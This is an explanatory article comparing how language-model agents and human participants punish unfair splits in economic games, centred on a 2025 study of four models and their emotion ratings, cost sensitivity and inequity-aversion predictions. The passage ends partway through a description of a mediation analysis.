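# How language-model agents differ from people in punishing unfairness: emotion, cost and severity

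## The games, the human results and the terms of comparison

Economists call decisions like the following one third-party punishment. An observer has 10 points. Two other players have earned 30 points together, and one of them, the divider, has kept 16 and given the other 14. The observer lost nothing and won't meet either player again. She can leave the split as it is, or give up some of her own points to wipe out the divider's 16. The computer sets the number she must give up, from 0 to 9. The other player keeps the 14 points either way, so nobody gains points from the punishment.

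In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave this decision to 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and 4,068 language-model agents. A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, prompted to act as a player, often with a described identity. Overall, the agents reported stronger feelings about unfair splits than people did, gave less weight to the cost of punishing, and punished small inequalities almost as often as large ones. Experiments with other games and models have found the opposite. Whether a model punishes more than people do depends on the rules of the game and on which people it is compared with.

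### The rules

The simplest of these games is the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. A divider who cared only about money would give nothing. Across many experiments, dividers give around a fifth of the sum on average.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Rejecting an offer of 2 points out of 10 costs the responder 2 points and the proposer 8, so rejection is a form of costly punishment. But the less fair the offer, the less the responder loses by rejecting it. A high rejection rate for low offers therefore cannot show whether responders were reacting to the unfairness or to the low cost of rejecting.

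Third-party punishment separates the two by adding an observer to the dictator game. Liu and colleagues used six splits of 30 points, from 15:15 to 20:10, and ten prices for punishing. Every player saw all sixty combinations in random order. The penalty always reduced the divider's earnings to zero, whereas other versions let the observer choose how much to take away.

In the public goods game several players contribute to a shared pool. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave each of four players 20 tokens per round and paid player $i$

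$$\pi_i = y - g_i + a\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j$$

where $y = 20$ is the endowment, $g_i$ is what player $i$ contributes, $n = 4$ is the size of the group and $a = 0.4$ is what each token in the pool returns to every member. A contributed token brings the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to its contributor. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32. A single free rider among three full contributors earns 44 and leaves the others with 24.

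In the version with punishment, players see one another's contributions and can then assign punishment points. Each point removes a tenth of the target's income for the round. One point costs the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30, so the price per point rises as a player buys more. A player who cares only about money would never buy points, so the threat of punishment should have no effect and contributions should be zero.

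### What people do

Punishment greatly increases cooperation. In groups that Fehr and Gächter reshuffled every round, the average contribution in the last of ten rounds was 1.9 tokens when players could not punish one another and 12.3 when they could. In groups that stayed together, the figures were 3.2 and 18.2, and 82.5% of players who could punish gave their whole endowment in the last round. Players were punished more the less they contributed. In the stable groups, those who fell 14 to 20 tokens short of the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, and each further token of shortfall added about 0.4 points. Punishment lowered group income by roughly 40% in the first round and raised it only in later rounds. In a 2002 follow-up, Fehr and Gächter made sure that no player met another twice, so that a punisher could not profit later from a reformed free rider. Punishment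 still sustained cooperation, which collapsed without it.

The standard experiment on observers is Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher's 2004 study of students in Zurich. The divider had 100 points and could give away 0 to 50 of them in steps of ten. The observer had 50 points, and each point she spent took 3 from the divider. Roughly 60% of the 22 observers punished at every transfer below half, but the amount spent depended on how unfair the transfer was. Observers spent an average of 14 points against a divider who gave nothing. This average fell by about 2.8 points for every extra 10 points given and was close to zero at the equal split.

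The main oddity that Liu and colleagues attribute to models is a threshold response, in which punishment jumps at the first departure from an equal split and then hardly rises. Yet the share of Fehr and Fischbacher's students who punished also jumped and then stayed flat. The students responded to severity by imposing larger fines, which an experiment with a single fixed penalty would not have shown.

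In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the split and the price of punishing did affect people's decision whether to punish at all. Their odds of punishing were multiplied by 0.37 when the receiver's share rose by one standard deviation (about 1.7 points in this design), and by 0.45 when the price rose by one standard deviation (about 2.9 points). The two experiments overlap little, though. Fehr and Fischbacher's mildest unfair split was 60:40, which corresponds to 18:12 in the 30-point game, the middle of Liu and colleagues' range. The 16:14 split has no counterpart in the Zurich experiment. The Zurich price was also fixed at one point for a three-point reduction, so the evidence here on how people respond to price comes only from the newer study.

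The usual benchmark for the ultimatum game is that responders reject offers below 20% of the sum about half the time, which Heffner and FeldmanHall (2022) describe as typical in *A probabilistic map of emotional experiences during competitive social interactions*. People who have been treated unfairly punish harder than onlookers do. Fehr and Fischbacher compared the two roles directly and found that victims spent about 4.5 points more on punishment for every 10 points withheld, while observers spent about 2.1 more. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, had found the same ordering in their own experiments. They note that the observers' fines in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment were too small to make selfishness unprofitable, perhaps only because there was a single observer. A comparison of models with people therefore has to keep the role constant, because a responder in an ultimatum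 game is a victim and the observer with 10 points is not.

There is also no single human rate to compare a model with. In the direct comparison, about a quarter of victims and two fifths of observers did not punish at any transfer. Punishment also depends on relationships. In a pilot experiment in *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment* (Xiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 136 Chinese undergraduates imagined that the divider was a close friend or a stranger, and they punished friends less. A further experiment found that when the divider was a friend, participants punished more if the victim was also the divider's friend. Liu and colleagues cite work that finds third-party punishment across cultures, but this does not mean that people punish by the same amount in every culture. Their own human sample had a mean age below 24, and the people in such comparisons are often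 students in Zurich or China.

### Anger, and doubts about the laboratory

Fehr and Gächter argue that people pay to punish low contributors because they are angry at them. They asked 33 people who had not played the game to imagine meeting a member of their group who had contributed 2 francs while the others gave 14 to 18. The average anger was 5.7 on a seven-point scale. When the others had given only 3 to 7 francs, it was 3.8. Anger thus rose with the shortfall, as punishment did in the games. But the anger was a response to an imagined situation, and the people who reported it were not the ones who punished, so the similarity cannot establish that anger caused the fines.

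Heffner and FeldmanHall doubt that anger is the right emotion. Their 715 ultimatum players marked how they felt about each offer on a grid of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how intense it is). The players had earlier placed twenty emotion words on the same grid, which let the researchers train a classifier to translate a position into a likely emotion. Before a rejection, the most likely emotions were sadness (13.5%), disappointment (12.8%) and disgust (12.5%). Anger came fifth at 10.3%, and ranked first only when the proposer offered 5 cents out of a dollar. The translation is rough, since the classifier picked the right word 36% of the time, against 5% by chance. When the researchers used each person's own map of the words, anger moved up to third. The result is still a reason for caution about the agents, because Liu and colleagues used the same two scales,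 and a very low valence score is compatible with disappointment as well as outrage.

People may also punish unfairness to strangers without feeling much anger. *Compassion meditators show less anger, less punishment, and more compensation of victims* (McCall, Steinbeis and colleagues, 2014) compared 18 Buddhist practitioners, who averaged some 40,000 hours of training, with 15 people who did not meditate. The meditators reported less anger at unfair offers and punished less when they were the victims. As observers, they punished about as much as the others, and their fines rose more steeply as the split became more unfair. With only 33 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the two groups of observers. If the result holds, though, it is risky to infer that people are angry from the fines they impose.

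A more basic objection is that unharmed observers may rarely punish outside experiments built to let them. Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough made this case in *Do humans really punish altruistically?* (2013). In their experiment, victims of unfairness punished but witnesses did not, and the witnesses felt something closer to envy of the divider's gains than to moral anger. They explained Fehr and Fischbacher's contrary result partly by its procedure. Observers in that study had to set a fine for every possible transfer before learning the real one, and people are poor at predicting how they will feel. (Fehr and Fischbacher had worried instead that deciding in advance would dampen emotion.) Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by showing one split at a time, but their observers could still only accept or punish, which could invite punishment. If the objection is right, the human benchmark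 is too high, and a model that punishes more than people in the laboratory differs even more from people elsewhere.

### A formula for disliking inequality

Envy has a standard place in the theory. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that players dislike earning less than others and, usually to a smaller degree, dislike earning more. This is inequity aversion. For $n$ players the utility of player $i$ is

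$$U_i(x) = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

Here $x$ is the list of everyone's earnings and $x_i$ is the player's own. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the player dislikes earning less than others, and $\beta_i$ how much they dislike earning more, with $\beta_i \leq \alpha_i$ and $0 \leq \beta_i < 1$. Dividing by $n-1$ averages over the other players. If both weights are zero, the player cares only about their own earnings.

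Applied to the observer with 10 points, it makes a definite prediction. Let the divider keep $15+d$ and give $15-d$, and let $c$ be the price. Dropping the subscripts, the observer's gain in utility from punishing instead of accepting is

$$\frac{\alpha(5+d-c)}{2} - \frac{\beta(10-c)}{2} - c$$

The gain grows by $\alpha/2$ with every point that the divider keeps back, with no jump between 15:15 and 16:14, and shrinks by at least 1 with every point of price. A sufficiently envious observer would even punish an equal split if punishment were free, because both players hold more than her 10 points. At 16:14, where $d = 1$, the first term is zero or negative once the price reaches 6, so no values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ make punishment worth paying for. Inequity aversion therefore does not describe an agent that regularly pays 6 points or more to punish a 16:14 split.

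People dislike inequality in itself. *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007) describes a game with no cooperation to reward or enforce, in which players still paid to lower and raise one another's incomes, and did so more when incomes were further apart. But that motive poorly explains wiping out a divider's 16 points, since this turns a 16:14 split into 0:14, which is much less equal.

### How a language model comes to play

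The researcher presents the game to the model as text. In Liu and colleagues' procedure, a system prompt (the model's standing instructions) gives the rules and the order of events, and a further prompt states the split and the price of punishing for that round. The model then writes numbers for valence and arousal, a decision to punish or accept, and a second pair of numbers for how it "feels" afterwards. This emotion self-report is text generated on request and does not prove that the model feels anything.

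A persona prompt, given before the game, assigns the agent the age, gender and traits of a particular person. Liu and colleagues wrote one for each of their 1,017 human participants, with scores for sensitivity to injustice, emotional reactivity, generosity towards others, depression and autistic traits, and tested them all on four models released between January 2024 and May 2025. Agents with personas came closer to the human pattern than agents without them. But a persona can also supply the reasons an agent gives for its choices. In an example from *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), an agent running on DeepSeek-V3 pays \$5 to punish an 18:12 split and cites its "high moral identity", altruistic tendency and empathic concern, which are the kinds of traits that a persona prompt supplies.

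The last setting is the sampling temperature. A language model gives every possible next piece of text a score $z$ and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. When $T$ is near zero, the model almost always picks the piece with the highest score. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and their checks at temperature 0 gave similar results. Agents run on the same model therefore differ only by persona and chance. The 4,068 agents are four models prompted many times, so the study's very small margins of error apply to those four models and not to language models in general.

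The agents are not paid, and their 10 points exist only in the prompt, so a model loses nothing by spending 9 of them. The human participants played for real but very small amounts of money. Each point was worth 0.01 RMB, so the most expensive punishment cost 0.09 RMB, and someone who never punished earned 6 RMB over sixty rounds.

### Three claims to keep apart

Three claims about the agents are easy to conflate: that they are angry, that they punish, and that they ignore the cost of punishing. Each needs its own evidence.

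The claim that agents report stronger emotion than people rests on ratings that run from −100 to +100 on both scales. People clicked a point on a grid, while models wrote numbers, so a −60 from a person may not mean the same as a −60 from a model. The ratings can show that a model's numbers are more extreme than people's and that the model's numbers vary with the split.

Another claim is that agents are less sensitive to cost, meaning that their rate of punishment falls less as the price rises. Whether this holds can depend on how the fall is measured. Suppose one player punishes 60% of the time when it is free and 20% at the highest price, while another goes from 99% to 93%. The first player is far more sensitive in percentage points, with a fall of 40 compared with 6. But the first player's odds of punishing fall by a factor of 6, and the second's by a factor of more than 7. A player that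 nearly always punishes has little room to show that price matters, and regressions of the kind Liu and colleagues fitted use odds.

The remaining claim is that agents punish more, which can mean more often or more harshly. Liu and colleagues write of more severe punishment, but every punishment in their game left the divider with nothing. Their data can therefore show only how often agents punish and how small an inequality triggers punishment. Liu and colleagues call the combination of frequent punishment and low tolerance for inequality hyper-fair. Measuring harshness requires a game in which the punisher chooses the size of the fine, as in Zurich.

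None of the three implies the others. An agent that followed the rule "punish any unequal split" would punish constantly and ignore the price without expressing any emotion in its answers. A person can be furious at a 20:10 split and still decline to pay 9 points to punish it.

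## Third-party punishment: how often models punish and how they respond to cost

People in the experiment by Liu and colleagues punished the divider in 35% of rounds. Agents running on o3-mini did so in 68%, on DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, on DeepSeek-V3 in 82% and on GPT-3.5 in 86%. The rates are comparable because people and agents faced the same sixty decisions. Agents on all four models punished at least about twice as often as people.

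The models differed in when they punished, though. DeepSeek-V3 punished nearly every unequal split and almost no equal ones. o3-mini punished less often when punishing was expensive, especially when the split was only slightly unequal. GPT-3.5 punished half of the equal splits, so its behavior is hard to describe as enforcing fairness.

### The players and their instructions

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,017 people through the online platforms Pavlovia and Prolific. Each participant had one matching agent from each of the four models, so the people made 61,020 decisions over the sixty rounds, and so did each model. The other two players were computer simulations for both people and agents.

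The four models form a two-by-two design that crosses developer with model type. GPT-3.5-turbo (the January 2024 version) and o3-mini (January 2025) come from OpenAI, while DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) and DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-V3, which Liu and colleagues call foundation models, answer directly. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which write out reasoning before they answer. The researchers collected all the agents' answers in June and July 2025.

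The agents' instructions differed slightly from the human version of the game. Payoffs were in dollars instead of points, so an agent read that it would earn 10 dollars by accepting and 10 dollars minus the price of punishment by punishing. The persona prompt ended by telling the agent to forget it was an AI model and be the human participant. The requests for emotion ratings, which people also received, themselves made punishment more common.

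### Odds, and a pair of numbers that do not agree

Liu and colleagues report the gap between models and people as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a punishment rate of 35% means odds of 0.54. In their regression, at the middle of the range of splits and prices, the odds of punishing were 11.7 times the human odds for o3-mini, 34.8 times for GPT-3.5 and 44.9 times for DeepSeek-R1.

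These odds ratios are much larger than the differences in how often people and models punish. In the same regression, a typical person punishes about 30% of the time at that middle point. DeepSeek-R1's odds of punishing there were 44.9 times as high, which corresponds to a rate of 95%, roughly three times the human rate.

The paper reports a coefficient of 18.33 and an odds ratio of 8.4 for DeepSeek-V3, and Liu and colleagues repeated both numbers in the version they posted in December 2025. At least one of the numbers must be wrong, because the odds ratio should equal $e$ raised to the coefficient, and $e^{18.33}$ is roughly 90 million.

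The enormous number probably reflects how DeepSeek-V3 behaved rather than a typing error. The model punished none of the equal splits and virtually all splits of 17:13 or worse. When behaviour is that close to a fixed rule, the odds approach infinity and a regression on odds has no sensible finite answer (statisticians call this separation). The 8.4 looks like the result of a cruder calculation, since the odds at a rate of 82% are about 8.4 times the odds at 35%. If so, it doesn't belong in the same list as the other three ratios, which would be about 4 for o3-mini, 7 for DeepSeek-R1 and 11 for GPT-3.5 if calculated the same way. The rates of 82% and 35% are safer to quote than either printed figure.

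### The jump at 16:14

Liu and colleagues also fitted a regression with a separate term for every combination of split and price. Adding up its terms recovers the share of players who punished in each of the sixty combinations. Averaging those shares over the ten prices gives the following punishment rates, in per cent:

| | 15:15 | 16:14 | 17:13 | 18:12 | 19:11 | 20:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
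| People | 10 | 15 | 32 | 44 | 52 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 1 | 65 | 81 | 85 | 88 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 90 | 93 | 94 | 94 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53 | 83 | 91 | 92 | 95 | 99 |

People usually don't punish a 16:14 split. Their punishment rate rises most between 16:14 and 17:13, and it is still rising at 20:10. DeepSeek-V3's rate rises almost entirely between 15:15 and 16:14. A player who punished every unequal split and no equal one would punish in 50 of the 60 rounds, or 83%, and DeepSeek-V3 punished in 82%. DeepSeek-R1 followed nearly the same pattern, except that it punished equal splits about as often as people did.

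The label "threshold response" fits these two models well but o3-mini less well. When punishing cost 9 points, o3-mini's punishment rate kept rising as the split became more unequal, from 1% at the equal split to 35% at 16:14, then 63%, 70%, 76% and 82% at 20:10. This graded response was at a higher level than the human one. Only when punishing was free or cost little did o3-mini treat all unequal splits much alike.

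Averaged over prices, GPT-3.5 punished an equal split about as often as people punished a 19:11 split. It punished more often as the split became less equal, but it did not reserve punishment for unequal splits.

When punishing is free, people's punishment rate also levels off as splits become more unequal. In that condition, 20% of people punished the equal split, 39% punished 16:14 and 69% punished 17:13, and from 18:12 onwards the rate stayed between 81% and 84%. A flat curve across the worse splits therefore doesn't by itself distinguish models from people. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 behave somewhat like people for whom punishment is always free, except that their punishment rate rises within a single point of inequality and levels off at a higher rate.

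The game's design also partly explains the flatness. An agent that always punishes a 17:13 split cannot punish a 20:10 split more often. Because the penalty was fixed, it also could not fine the worse divider more heavily, whereas the students in Zurich did.

The difference between 35% and 82% was measured on mildly unequal splits. Even at 20:10, the receiver got a third of the sum, whereas many dividers in ordinary dictator games keep everything. The gap would probably shrink with more unequal splits, because the human rate was still rising at the end of the range while the models' rates had little room to rise.

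The wording of the system prompt may also explain why the jump comes exactly at 16:14. The prompt told the agents that a split of exactly 15 dollars each may indicate a fair distribution, and then added, "Other allocations are not absolutely fair." An agent that enforced this sentence as a rule would produce DeepSeek-V3's row in the table. Liu and colleagues describe the prompt as the counterpart of the instructions people saw on screen, so the wording alone is unlikely to explain the gap between models and people. It could still explain much of the gap if models apply instructions more literally than people do. Running the game without the sentence would be a simple test.

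### What happens as punishing gets more expensive

For price, the clearest view comes from the mildest and the worst of the unequal splits. These are again the percentages of players who punished:

| | 16:14, free | 16:14, 9 points | 20:10, free | 20:10, 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39 | 9 | 84 | 32 |
| o3-mini | 99 | 35 | 100 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98 | 85 | 99 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
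| GPT-3.5 | 70 | 89 | 99 | 99 |

Across all five unequal splits, the share of people who punished fell from 71% when punishment was free to 19% at the highest price. The rate fell from 99% to 65% for o3-mini and from 99% to 88% for DeepSeek-R1, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed at around 98% or higher. For GPT-3.5, it rose from 86% to 95%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models were less sensitive to cost than people. Measured in percentage points, this is true of every model on average, but not of o3-mini at 16:14, where the model's punishment rate dropped by 64 points and the human rate by 30. This difference is partly because the human rate could not have dropped much further.

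Measured in odds, both reasoning models were more sensitive to price than people, the reverse of the result in percentage points. Between the lowest and the highest price, the odds of punishing an unequal split fell by a factor of about 10 for people, about 12 for DeepSeek-R1 and about 70 for o3-mini, though the o3-mini figure is rough because odds become very unstable near 100%. The regression on odds gave the same ordering. At a middling split, a price increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of punishing by 0.45 for people, 0.38 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.36 for o3-mini. It is therefore safe to call DeepSeek-V3 less sensitive to cost than people, but this is true of the reasoning models only in percentage points.

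Percentage points are the natural measure for comparing how much agents spend on punishment. A player who never spent points on punishment kept 600 over the sixty rounds, and one who punished in every round would have given up 270 of them. Based on the rates above, people gave up about 71 points on average, o3-mini about 169, DeepSeek-R1 about 209, DeepSeek-V3 about 221 and GPT-3.5 about 237.

GPT-3.5's reversed response to price is somewhat suspect. A price increase of one standard deviation multiplied its odds of punishing by about 1.65, but its punishment rate did not rise steadily. It punished the equal split 42% of the time when punishing was free, 29% at a price of 1, 83% at 4, 35% at 5 and 57% at 9. It is difficult to see what preference about money or fairness would produce this sequence.

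o3-mini also drops noticeably between 4 and 5, from 77% to 58% at 16:14, while people's rates hardly change between those two prices. The prompt gave a "cost level" as well as the number of dollars, and a change of label at that point could produce such a drop, but this is a guess.

GPT-3.5 also played under different instructions from the other models, because it initially refused more than 90% of the prompts. Liu and colleagues gave this model alone a system message that cast it as a fictional participant and included the words "This is a hypothetical task with no real consequences." The message gives the model a good reason to ignore the cost of punishing, so it might explain a punishment rate that stays flat as the cost rises, but not one that increases. Still, GPT-3.5 is the weakest basis for generalizing about how models respond to cost.

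The models had nothing real to lose, which may partly explain why they responded less to price. It can't be the full explanation, because the people were playing for tiny sums and the price still cut their punishment rate by more than two thirds. People seem to have treated the points as worth keeping within the game, and o3-mini partly did so too.

### What inequity aversion predicts

Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives a useful comparison here because it says exactly when an observer who dislikes inequality should pay. Take an observer with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, who dislikes being behind four times as much as being ahead. If she accepts a 16:14 split, she has 10 points and trails the others by 6 and 4:

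$$U_{\text{accept}} = 10 - \frac{6 + 4}{2} = 5$$

If she pays $c$ to punish, she has $10-c$, the divider has 0 and the receiver has 14. She is now ahead of one player and behind the other:

$$U_{\text{punish}} = (10-c) - \frac{14-(10-c)}{2} - \frac{0.25\,(10-c)}{2}$$

At a price of 1 this is 5.375, so she punishes. At a price of 2 it is 4, so she accepts.

Accepting gives her a utility of 5 for all six splits, because the other two players always hold 30 points between them and neither ever has less than she does. Punishing a 20:10 split, the most unequal in the experiment, gives her a utility of 6 at a price of 2 points and 4.625 at a price of 3, so she will pay up to 2 points to punish it. She will pay up to 1 point to punish the mildest unfair split.

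More generally, let the divider keep $15+d$. Her gain from punishing is

$$1.25 + 0.5\,d - 1.375\,c$$

which rises steadily with the inequality and falls steeply with the price. At $d = 0$ and $c = 0$ it is still positive, so she also punishes an equal split when this is free, out of envy and not to enforce equal sharing.

Some of the human behaviour looks like envy of the two richer players. A fifth of people punished the equal split when punishment was free, and people punished less often as the price rose and more often as inequality grew. DeepSeek-V3 never punished an equal split at any price, so envy does not describe its behaviour.

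The theory explains punishment at high prices even less well. As shown earlier, no values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ justify paying 6 points or more to punish a 16:14 split. At those prices, people still punished that split about 9% of the time, o3-mini 42%, DeepSeek-R1 85%, GPT-3.5 88% and DeepSeek-V3 92%. Nearly a third of people also broke the theory's limits by paying 9 points to punish a 20:10 split, which would require $\alpha$ to exceed $\beta$ by more than 18. A concern for equality between the other two players doesn't explain punishing a 16:14 split either, because doing so widens the gap between them from 2 points to 14.

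A better description of DeepSeek-V3 would give the observer a fixed benefit from punishing any unequal split, the same whatever the size of the inequality. If that benefit is worth more than 9 points, she punishes every unequal split at every price and leaves equal splits alone. This restates the behaviour rather than explaining it, but it distinguishes enforcing a norm from disliking an unequal outcome. Describing people seems to require both motives. Their punishment varies with the size of the inequality, which a single fixed benefit for everyone would not produce. They are also willing to pay high prices to punish, which inequity aversion alone would not produce, at least with plausible weights.

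### Personas, temperature and the number of agents

The personas do not appear to cause the extra punishment. They contain a score for sensitivity to injustice, the average score for comparison and a note on what a high score means, which could easily have primed agents to be indignant. Liu and colleagues therefore ran another 1,017 agents per model without personas. GPT-3.5 punished in 85% of rounds without personas and 86% with them, o3-mini in 75% and 68%, DeepSeek-V3 in 83% and 82%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 83% and 79%. Personas thus made three of the models slightly less punitive and barely changed GPT-3.5. Without personas, both DeepSeek models punished at the same rate as an agent that punishes every unequal split and no equal one.

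Personas mainly make agents differ more from one another in how often they punish. Without personas, the standard deviation of the punishment rate across agents was between 1 and 3 percentage points for every model. With personas, it was 18 points for o3-mini, 11 for DeepSeek-R1, 5 for GPT-3.5 and 3 for DeepSeek-V3, whose agents are still close to a single player answering repeatedly. Across people it was 21 points, since some hardly ever punished and others did so most of the time.

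Liu and colleagues also checked whether agents differ from one another in the same way people do. For every two combinations of split and price, they calculated how strongly punishing in one was associated with punishing in the other. They then correlated each model's set of associations with the human set. With personas, the correlation was 0.65 for o3-mini, 0.41 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.26 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.04 for GPT-3.5. Without personas, no model reached 0.1. Personas therefore made o3-mini agents differ from one another somewhat as people do, but had almost no such effect on GPT-3.5 agents.

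Personas bring the spread of agents' behaviour closer to the human one partly by exaggerating how well the questionnaires predict punishment. Age, gender, justice sensitivity and the other traits in the personas were more strongly related to punishment among agents than among the people they were based on.

Liu and colleagues checked the effect of sampling temperature only on the two DeepSeek models, with personas in place. DeepSeek-V3 punished in 81% of rounds at temperature 0 and 82% at temperature 1, while DeepSeek-R1 punished in 79% at both settings. Random sampling therefore does not explain the high punishment rates of these two models. Liu and colleagues did not run this check on GPT-3.5, whose answers look the most erratic.

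### The same game in a smaller simulation

In a related project, *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same sixty rounds with other models. They compared 104 agents in a simulated society called ProSim with 54 people recruited online. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller ones, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The team drew the personas' age, income and education from Chinese population statistics, and traits such as empathic concern and moral identity from typical distributions, rather than copying particular people.

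Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agents punished unfair dividers and responded to both the size of the inequality and the price. This is compatible with the verdict of Liu and colleagues, though it sounds more favourable to the models. An agent whose punishment rate falls from 99% to 88% is responding to price, but by far fewer percentage points than people do.

The agreement between the two studies is only limited evidence that the findings replicate. Yujia Zhou and Zhen Wu co-wrote both papers, and both studies use the same task, including the 30 dollars and the all-or-nothing penalty, so a weakness of the game would affect both results. ProSim is also far smaller, with 104 agents and 54 people, although the number of agents matters less than the number of distinct models.

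In another part of ProSim, agents and people rated on a seven-point scale how willing they were to help, donate, volunteer, cooperate, share information and recycle, with and without an economic incentive. The incentives were highly effective for people but had mixed effects on the models. Only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 became more willing in all six situations, and their willingness increased less than people's did. Zhou and colleagues infer that monetary cues are less salient for language models than for people.

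That fits the weak response to price in the punishment game, though DeepSeek-V3 behaved differently in the two studies. It was one of the two models that responded most reliably to incentives in ProSim, but in Liu and colleagues' game it punished almost regardless of price. These results don't contradict each other, because stating a willingness to help is a different task from paying to punish, and the personas also differed. But they make it less likely that DeepSeek-V3 disregards money wherever it appears in a prompt.

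## Statistical evidence that reported emotion predicts punishment

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, both people and agents punished more when they reported feeling worse about a split. Compared with people, this correlation was much stronger in o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and weaker in GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents use something like emotion to decide. Another explanation fits the correlations about as well. The split and the persona may shape both the emotion rating and the choice, and the agent writes both in one answer.

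### What people and agents reported

In each round, players rated valence and arousal from −100 to +100 twice, once about the split and once after choosing. Adding up the terms of the regression that Liu and colleagues fitted gives these averages for the first rating:

| | Valence, equal split | Valence, unequal split | Arousal, equal split | Arousal, unequal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | −4 | 6 | 2 |
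| o3-mini | 31 | −30 | 14 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | −52 | 9 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58 | −22 | 13 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5 | −35 | −44 | 21 | 25 |

On average, people rated unequal splits just below neutral, and their arousal was slightly lower than at equal splits. Even in the rounds in which they went on to punish, their first valence rating averaged −6, compared with −51 for DeepSeek-R1. The splits were only mildly unequal and the stakes were tiny, which may explain the weak reactions.

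GPT-3.5 reported negative emotions about both equal and unequal splits, and its ratings were more negative than people's. Its ratings of the two kinds of split differed by 9 points, compared with 14 among people, so it reacted less to unfairness.

The personas do not explain the extreme numbers. Without personas, the average valence over all sixty rounds moved from −40 to −32 for DeepSeek-R1 and from −43 to −55 for GPT-3.5, and hardly changed for the other two models.

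However, people and agents gave their ratings under different conditions. People rated the split before they learned the price of punishing. Agents received the split and the price in the same prompt and had to give both ratings and their choice in a single line, so their rating of the split could depend on the price. DeepSeek-V3's first valence rating fell by 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in price, while the human rating barely changed.

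The prompt also contained a sample answer, in which a player with a valence of −33 punishes and then reports +24. Liu and colleagues found the same emotional pattern in three of the four models. The sample gave an arousal of 47 after punishing, and GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 reported averages of 44 to 46, while people reported 24. This could be a coincidence, and running the game with a different sample answer would show whether it is.

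### Worse feelings, more punishment

Liu and colleagues measured the link between emotion ratings and punishment choices with partial correlations, which remove the influence of a third variable, here the price of punishing. A value of −1 would mean that punishment rises perfectly in line with bad feeling, and 0 would mean that the two are unrelated. For unequal splits, the correlation between valence and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that the two have in common, which is 53% for o3-mini and under 4% for people.

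The correlations for arousal, in the same order, are 0.69, 0.62, 0.41, 0.19 and 0.09, almost the same as those for valence but with the sign reversed. Arousal adds little separate evidence, because agents that reported very negative valence evidently also reported high arousal. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 100 agents, by some of the same researchers, in which reported emotion correlated with punishment.

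These correlations control for price but not for persona. A persona with high scores for justice sensitivity and emotional reactivity may lead a model both to write an extreme rating and to punish. The two would then be correlated even if the rating had no influence on the choice. Temperament could produce the same effect in people, but they were not given a written description of how emotional they were. Consistent with this, the traits predicted both ratings and punishment more strongly among agents than among people.

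DeepSeek-V3's figure needs separate caution. This model punished almost every unequal split, so its correlation rests on a small number of exceptions.

### Feelings after the choice

Liu and colleagues say that punishing made players feel better, and compare this to the warm glow people get from helping others. They measured the change in valence between the first and second ratings. People's valence rose almost equally after accepting (18.0 points) and after punishing (18.7). DeepSeek-R1's valence rose by 38 points after accepting and 70 after punishing, o3-mini's by 29 and 42, and DeepSeek-V3's by 19 and 37. GPT-3.5's valence rose by about 25 points after accepting but fell by 12 after punishing.

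But on all four models, agents gave lower final valence ratings after punishing than after accepting. DeepSeek-R1's valence averaged 17 after punishing, the same as people's, and 29 after accepting. Its valence rose more than people's after punishing only because it started lower. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of punishing, because more than half of the splits that agents accepted were equal, and most of the models rated equal splits as pleasant from the start.

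The correlations between punishment and the change in valence add little further support, because they largely repeat the earlier correlations with the sign reversed. They were 0.72 for o3-mini, 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3 (GPT-3.5's was −0.43). Liu and colleagues calculated the change by subtracting the first rating from the second, so a player who starts lower has a larger rise unless the second rating is lower too.

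### How much of the effect of unfairness passes through the rating

A mediation analysis divides the effect of one thing on another into a part that passes through something in between and a part that does not. Here it asks how much of the effect of an unequal split on punishment passes through the reported feeling. Liu and colleagues fitted two regressions to the unequal splits. Leaving out the terms for price, they are

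$$M = aX + \dots \qquad\qquad Y = c'X + bM + \dots$$

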